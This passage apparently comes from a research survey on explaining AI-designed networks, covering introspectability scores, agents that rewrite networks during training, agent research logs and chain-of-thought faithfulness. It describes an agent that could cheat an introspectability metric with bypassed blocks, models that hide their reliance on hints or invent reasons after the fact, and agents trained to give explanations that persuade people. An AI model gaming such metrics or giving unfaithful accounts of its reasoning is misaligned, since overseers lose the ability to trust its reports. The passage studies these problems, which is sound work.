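A high value means that pictures of cats and pictures of trucks produce clearly different activity, which someone inspecting the network can see. The search kept every design that no other design beat on both scores, rather than combining the two scores into one, so that people could choose a compromise afterward.

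| Image task | What the search scored | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet-16-120 (120 classes) | Accuracy only | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

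The best accuracy barely fell, but the most accurate network was not the most introspectable one. Carmichael and colleagues found a clear trade-off between the two scores, and it was sharper on harder tasks. Accurate designs had more convolutions, which apply learned filters to an image, while introspectable ones had more pooling layers, which average neighboring values. The introspectable designs did help with debugging. When the researchers mislabeled a fifth of the images, the activity of highly introspectable networks was better at revealing which ones.

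The measure is also easy to cheat. A designer could add blocks that produce different activity for each class and have the output bypass them, which would raise the score without making any decision easier to understand. Carmichael and colleagues point this out. Their search couldn't do this because none of its 15,625 blocks included the trick, but a coding agent that can write any code might well find it.

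A newer method applies the same idea to written reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The method improved all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because training had compressed it. It also improved models with undamaged reasoning. The reward favors reasoning that predicts what the model will do, but that reasoning may not reveal why the model does it.

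A design search could use such measures as a limit, rejecting any candidate that does too much reasoning without writing it out. A small search couldn't apply this limit, because a model trained for five minutes can't reason in any form. A rule about the code, such as a ban on running the same layers twice, would work at any scale, but it would rule out any performance gains from recurrence and cover only the structures that somebody thought to list.

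### An agent that redesigns a network during training

So far, the design has come first and the weights second. A company called doubleAI has mixed the two. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a network's internal state during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the loss, the optimizer or the architecture. In symbols, ordinary training under a fixed design *d* updates the weights *w* at each step:

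new *w* = *U*(*w*, *d*).

With the agent *A* in the loop, the design changes too, and the change depends on the weights:

new *d* = *A*(*d*, *w*).

The agent often writes a small program and inserts it into the network as a *code layer*. Training then adjusts the weights around the program, including how much the network relies on it. One experiment used CLRS-Text, a set of problems based on classical algorithms. A transformer trained in the normal way could solve problems of the sizes it was trained on but often failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the agent and worked on its own network, raising its accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems from 64% to 71%. These are early results from the company that built the system.

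Code layers can make a network easier to understand but its design harder to explain. A code layer is a program that people can read, and it may do a job that would otherwise have been spread over many unreadable weights. But the reason for the layer lies in the weights as they were when the agent read them, so an engineer who wants to explain the design needs the saved weights from that moment and some way of interpreting them. doubleAI also found a difference between growing layers during training and putting the same layers in at the start, so the finished code isn't enough to reproduce the network.

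Some of the code layers are also hard to follow. The company calls them "alien", and one of them computes gradients of the network's internal state while the network processes an input, then uses them to correct that state. To decide where layers were needed, the agent invented a tool called the *phantom gradient*, which shows what the network needs but isn't getting. This is close to the automatic interpretability that Ecoffet and colleagues hoped for, except that the agent built the tool to improve the network, not to explain it to people.

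In principle, people can still separate the design from the weights when the design changes during training. If the training program saves a copy of the weights and the agent's measurements at each design change, people can treat the run as a series of ordinary runs, each with a fixed design. They would then have a series of designs and sets of weights to explain instead of one of each. Learned optimizers, whose update rule is itself a neural network, blur the line between design and weights in a way that record-keeping can't fix.

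### Which opacity matters more for safety?

A model's weights determine what it does, including whether it deceives its users, and two training runs of the same design might differ on this. Byrnes expects people to understand the learning algorithm behind general intelligence, but he still expects it to be very hard to make the trained system pursue the right goals. He says he has no idea whether an algorithm designed by people or one found by search would be easier to make safe. When Field and colleagues asked about milestones on the way to automated AI research, a scientist at a leading AI company named the point at which "we can't understand how the model works at all".

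The argument for worrying about designs is that each one can affect many models. A laboratory can retrain or withdraw one bad model, but a design that makes written reasoning unnecessary affects every model trained under it, and competitors may copy it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare someone who runs an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but can't foresee the products. On this view, checking each finished model comes too late to influence what kinds of models laboratories build.

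Weights matter more than designs for deciding whether to release a particular model, and even a complete design rationale would not replace testing it. Over a longer period, designs may matter more, because they determine whether the tests keep working. To judge whether they will, an overseer needs to know whether the layers loop, whether the model can pass information along without writing it down, and whether training put pressure on what it wrote. Someone with the code and the training records can usually answer these questions without a full explanation of the design, such as why a learning rate of 0.008 beats 0.004.

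Outsiders can't yet say for certain whether Astra uses a looped architecture, because OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. OpenAI's engineers presumably know. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning and the relevant details of its architecture. They list this first among five things to disclose, because outsiders need it to check the other four. At least one of the three leading American developers has reported on each item, but none of the three has reported on all five.

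## Logs and explanations written by the AI agents that search

The reasons for a design are easiest to record while the design is being chosen. A language-model agent can record them as it works, noting what it expects from an edit, what the loss curve looked like and why it gave up on an idea. Horvitz and West want explanations of this kind. People often skip such notes, so an agent's search could leave more evidence than a human project. That evidence helps only if it is true and somebody can read it.

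### What agents already write down

In March 2026, an agent running on behalf of Karpathy posted a report on its overnight autoresearch run. The report listed the seven biggest wins, the dead ends and every experiment. The agent had started by applying the improvements from an earlier report, and noted which ones it could confirm. The new report also included instructions for other agents for writing similar reports.

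Wen and colleagues argue for what they call "richer logs of science". Their agents recorded every negative result and every setting that didn't work, without being asked. Future agents could train on these logs, and researchers could search them before repeating a failure. The nine agents also benefited from each other's findings themselves. In development runs, they used these findings best when each agent had a full copy in its own sandbox. With a keyword search, they tended to miss findings they didn't already know to look for.

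Some systems give the log a fixed structure. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes research on a four-legged robot, the system keeps unresolved hypotheses and failed explanations on file from one batch of experiments to the next. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent records each hypothesis, the tests, the evidence, and its confidence in the hypothesis before and after testing. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the agent gave high initial confidence only to hypotheses that deserved it, or tested those hypotheses too weakly to overturn them. The paper discusses both explanations for its own results.

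A complete log can record bad reasoning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, and then guessed without looking at the list. Another agent, running a physics simulation, mistook a directory for a file. It kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors and blamed the problem on the heating rate, so someone who read only its explanation would have tried to fix the heating rate.

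### An agent that has to predict its results

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tried to get better reasons from an agent by making it follow the scientific method. The agent had to write a program that finds short DNA patterns that a given protein binds to. In each round it wrote down a hypothesis and the range it expected the score to fall in, then wrote the code and ran the test. In the next round it had to explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When the agent was only told to follow the scientific method, it would write the hypothesis afterward, skip the prediction or explain away surprises. Smith therefore made it save the prediction to a file before it wrote any code.

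The search produced a program that scored 0.842 on average, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. The score is the probability that the program ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy. Each accepted version came with its hypothesis, its code changes and its effect on the score, which is most of what an engineer would want from a design record.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method had contributed anything. In a preregistered experiment, ten agents worked with each of several cut-down versions of the system. Smith also had the same language model make many independent attempts, with no log and no feedback, and calculated the expected best score out of 15 attempts. The scores come from the small test set that the agents worked on.

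| What the agent had | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, the test, a starting program and its last attempt | 0.891 |
| The full method without predictions | 0.848 |
| 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| The full method | 0.803 |

Ten runs per version are too few to show that dropping the predictions helped, but nothing suggests that making them helped either. The full method also used seven to eight times as many tokens as the 15 independent attempts. On a larger test that the agents had not seen, the best programs from the first, third and fourth rows scored within 0.004 of each other.

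The predictions were poor. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of scores fell within the range the agent had predicted. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the agents didn't get better with practice.

Smith measured whether writing down reasons improves the program, not whether it helps a reader understand it. A prediction made before the test has some value even when it's wrong, because the reader can see that it was wrong. But an agent that often mispredicts what its edits will do probably can't correctly explain why they work either. Even a correct prediction isn't strong evidence that the stated reason is right, since the score can fall in the predicted range for a different reason.

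Smith concludes that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing" of what a model learned in training. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one problem and one language model, GLM-4.7. If it is true of this search, though, the hypotheses in the log are commentary on the program and had little to do with how the agent found it.

The experiment gives some support to Wen and colleagues' view that agents gain from reading detailed results. Among agents without the scientific method, those that saw results for each protein averaged 0.861, compared with 0.823 for those that saw a single overall score. However, agents with the full method did not benefit from the detailed results.

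### A search model trained to give reasons

*Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents each design as a string of digits, one for each choice. A 3 in fifth place might stand for a certain type of layer at a certain point in the network. At each step, a language model receives up to 200 earlier strings with their scores and picks the most promising string from a pool of new ones.

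To find out how such a searcher decides, they trained a model to write out its reasoning before it picks. They rewarded it for choosing the best string in the pool and for using the right format. The reward did not depend on whether the written reasons were true or had led to the choice. The researchers then collected 2,500 search steps on each of two tasks and had another language model sort the reasons into six types. Early in a search, the model mostly described its choice as a small change to a string that had scored well. Later, on an image classification task, it more often cited a specific digit at a specific position.

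Hu and colleagues believe this reasoning reveals the searcher's internal decision-making, but the model that ran their main searches didn't write any. They treat the reasoning model as a faithful stand-in because the two perform about equally well (73.1% and 73.0% accuracy on one benchmark), but two searchers can get the same score in different ways. The written reasons also refer to digits, so an engineer who learns that strings with a 3 in fifth place score well still has to look up what the 3 means and work out why that layer helps.

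Reasons like this are at least easy to check. For the image classification task, researchers have already trained all 15,625 possible networks, each defined by six digits with five possible values. Without training anything, an engineer could compare the average accuracy of the 3,125 networks whose fifth digit is 3 with that of the other 12,500.

### Do the written reasons drive the choice?

An agent's stated reason for an edit can be wrong about why the agent made the edit or about why the edit works. Suppose an agent halves the *batch size*, the amount of text the network processes before each update, only because it has seen many programs with small batches. It then writes that smaller batches allow more updates. The agent made up this reason afterward, but the reason may still explain why the edit works. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what drives a model's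 answer.

Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from planting a cue in a question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers reordered the answer options to favor one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option and justified it at length without mentioning the order. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The problem persists in newer models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. When these models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

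Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also cites a finding that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) discusses a study in which the influence of written reasoning depended on training and on how much computation the problem required, not on the model's size.

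Unfaithful reasoning may also come with warning signs. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of their answers when their reasoning was less faithful. In one model, wrong answers depended more than right ones on steps that shouldn't have affected them. On a set of mathematics problems, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored worse on this measure than a randomly chosen right one about 76% of the time. The link was weaker in other models, and in some cases almost absent.

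Some researchers object that planted cues are too strict a test. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model that doesn't mention a cue may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one, because it had limited room to write. The difference matters for design records because an engineer can use an incomplete reason, but a false one may lead to a bad decision.

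These studies tested answers to questions, not edits to training recipes. If their results carry over, the reasons an agent gives for simple, familiar edits are the least likely to reflect how it chose them, because a model can propose such edits without working anything out. A long diagnosis is more likely to depend on what the agent wrote, as when an agent traced a slow training program to a graphics card's power limit.

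*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a direct test of whether a model's explanation is faithful. Researchers change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether its behavior changes to match. If an agent writes that it halved the batch size because runs last only five minutes, an engineer can give it the same file with a limit of ten hours. If the agent still halves the batch size, the time limit probably wasn't its reason.

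### More text than people can read

One run of the full method produced about 5 million tokens of output, by Smith's figures. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read it all.

Even much smaller searches are hard to follow. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and graduate students to explore a ShinkaEvolve run with only 50 programs. One complained that there was a lot of information but none of it helped. Two found the language model's short descriptions of its edits the most useful part, but the interface made these easy to miss.

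Liang and colleagues then built EvoMaestro, a tool that shows the programs as a tree and highlights any that score at least 15% better than the program they came from. Users can ask a language model to explain a program and attach notes to particular lines of code. They can also steer the search while it runs by suggesting a change in plain English, merging two programs, or banning one so the search stops building on it.

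One of the researchers used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over a week on the problem of routing traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the best program never ran for more than 20 of its permitted 50 seconds, so he suggested that it keep searching until time ran out. This raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the earlier program with a complementary one gave 45,000, and the best of the 200 or so programs eventually reached 45,800. There was no run without his guidance for comparison, so the automatic search might have reached the same score on its own.

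In a separate study, 12 people rated their understanding of a search at 6.2 out of 7 on average with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve's own interface. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, so a fluent but false explanation could also raise them. Liang and colleagues warn that users may miss errors in the generated explanations, especially outside their own expertise.

EvoMaestro also relies on the agent's account when it groups programs, because by default it judges their similarity from the agent's written descriptions and reasoning. If an agent described an old idea as a new one, the program would appear far from the programs it most resembles. Users can switch to comparing the code itself. Liang and colleagues don't claim that the interface would work for thousands of programs, and FunSearch went through about a million.

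### Reasons from experiments

Researchers can also get reasons without asking the agent. The explainable benchmarking that van Stein and colleagues propose is one step in a longer cycle:

1. A language model proposes algorithms.
2. Benchmarking shows which components matter, and on which problems.
3. Researchers measure features of the problems, such as whether they have many separate peaks, and group similar problems into classes.
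4. They turn the findings into design rules for each class and use the rules to guide the next search.

The "no free lunch" theorems motivate the third step. They imply that no optimization algorithm is better than another when performance is averaged over all possible problems. (The theorems' assumptions fail for continuous problems, but that class is too broad to give much guidance.) An algorithm does well because it suits some structure in the problems it is used on, so a full explanation of its success has to identify that structure. For example, if an algorithm outperforms others because it adjusts its own step size, the explanation has to include the kind of problem for which this adjustment helps.

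Van Stein and colleagues present the cycle as a vision and have no results for it yet. They concede that current measures of problem structure are limited in scale and in their use on real problems.

### Checking one reason

An engineer who doubts a single reason the agent gave for a gain can test it with less work, even if the agent made the reason up. The engineer finds a condition under which the gain should vanish if the reason is right, then runs the old and new designs under that condition and compares them.

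Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026), an agent's own journal, records that the agent halved the batch size from 2¹⁸ to 2¹⁷ tokens and the score improved from 1.0591 to 1.0472 bits per byte. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that halving the batch size also produced the biggest single gain in another autoresearch session.

Suppose the agent's stated reason is that smaller batches fit more updates into five minutes. The new design made 1,357 updates. If the chip processed text at the same speed before, the old design made about 680. There are at least two rival explanations:

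- *The updates were too small.* The weights hadn't moved far enough after 680 updates. Twice as many updates moved them further, but doubling the learning rate would have worked as well. The journal contains a hint of this, since raising one of the learning rates had earlier lowered the score from 1.1186 to 1.0776.
- *Noise helps.* Smaller batches make each gradient noisier, and some noise may be good for training.

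Two experiments can separate the three explanations. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts, compared with the old design.

| Experiment | More updates help | The updates were too small | Noise helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch, stopped after 680 updates | No gain | No gain | Some gain |
| Large batch, learning rate doubled, five minutes | Little or no gain | Most of the gain | Little or no gain |

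The first experiment follows directly from the stated reason. Both should use the same learning-rate schedule relative to the length of the run. The small-batch run trains on only half as much text as the old design, so its score may get worse, which could hide a small benefit of the noise.

If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002 (an invented figure), three runs of each design would measure the difference with a standard error of

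0.002 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.0016.

The original gain is about seven times as large, so three runs should be enough. Three runs each of the old design, the new design and the two experiments would take less than an hour.

If neither experiment shows a gain, the results support the stated reason, and the engineer has good grounds to believe that the number of updates matters for this network, data and chip. The engineer can also predict that the smaller batch should help less in a day-long run, which has time for plenty of updates with either batch size. If there is still a gain at 680 updates, the stated reason is wrong or incomplete, and the smaller batch may be worth keeping in long runs too.

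A pass doesn't show that the agent made the edit for this reason. It also doesn't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of, or show how the smaller batch will interact with later edits. The first experiment alone would have been a weak test, because two of the three explanations predict the same result. Agents that check their own reasons may well stop after an experiment like that. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that few research agents test whether an effect persists after a change that should remove it if a rival explanation were correct.

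### "Alien science" and training for legibility

This check requires a reason that people can turn into an experiment. Wen and colleagues say that people can still understand their agents' ideas, which use familiar tools such as consistency checks and probability theory. They expect that rewarding only outcomes will lead to ideas that are hard to verify. If it does, science will become "merely hill-climbing" and will no longer be about understanding. Anthropic calls the possible result "alien science" and warns that such ideas could also contain flaws that people can't easily catch. This is a forecast, and the complexity of the agents' methods had so far leveled off.

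As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose training agents to produce work that people can follow, which they call *legibility training*, but they don't say how to do it. The choice of reward would matter a great deal, because agents rewarded for explanations that people found convincing would learn to convince people. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes this problem in models that learn to give reasons that satisfy human evaluators. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others.

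A reward based on prediction would be harder to earn with an explanation that merely sounds convincing. A reader who has seen only the agent's explanation would predict the results of a few new experiments, such as the two in the table, and the agent would earn credit when the predictions were correct. Researchers have already tried related training on ordinary written reasoning. A search agent could still cheat by choosing edits with obvious effects, so developers would have to reward good designs as well. Testing each explanation would also require several training runs, which is practical when a run takes five minutes but not when it takes weeks.
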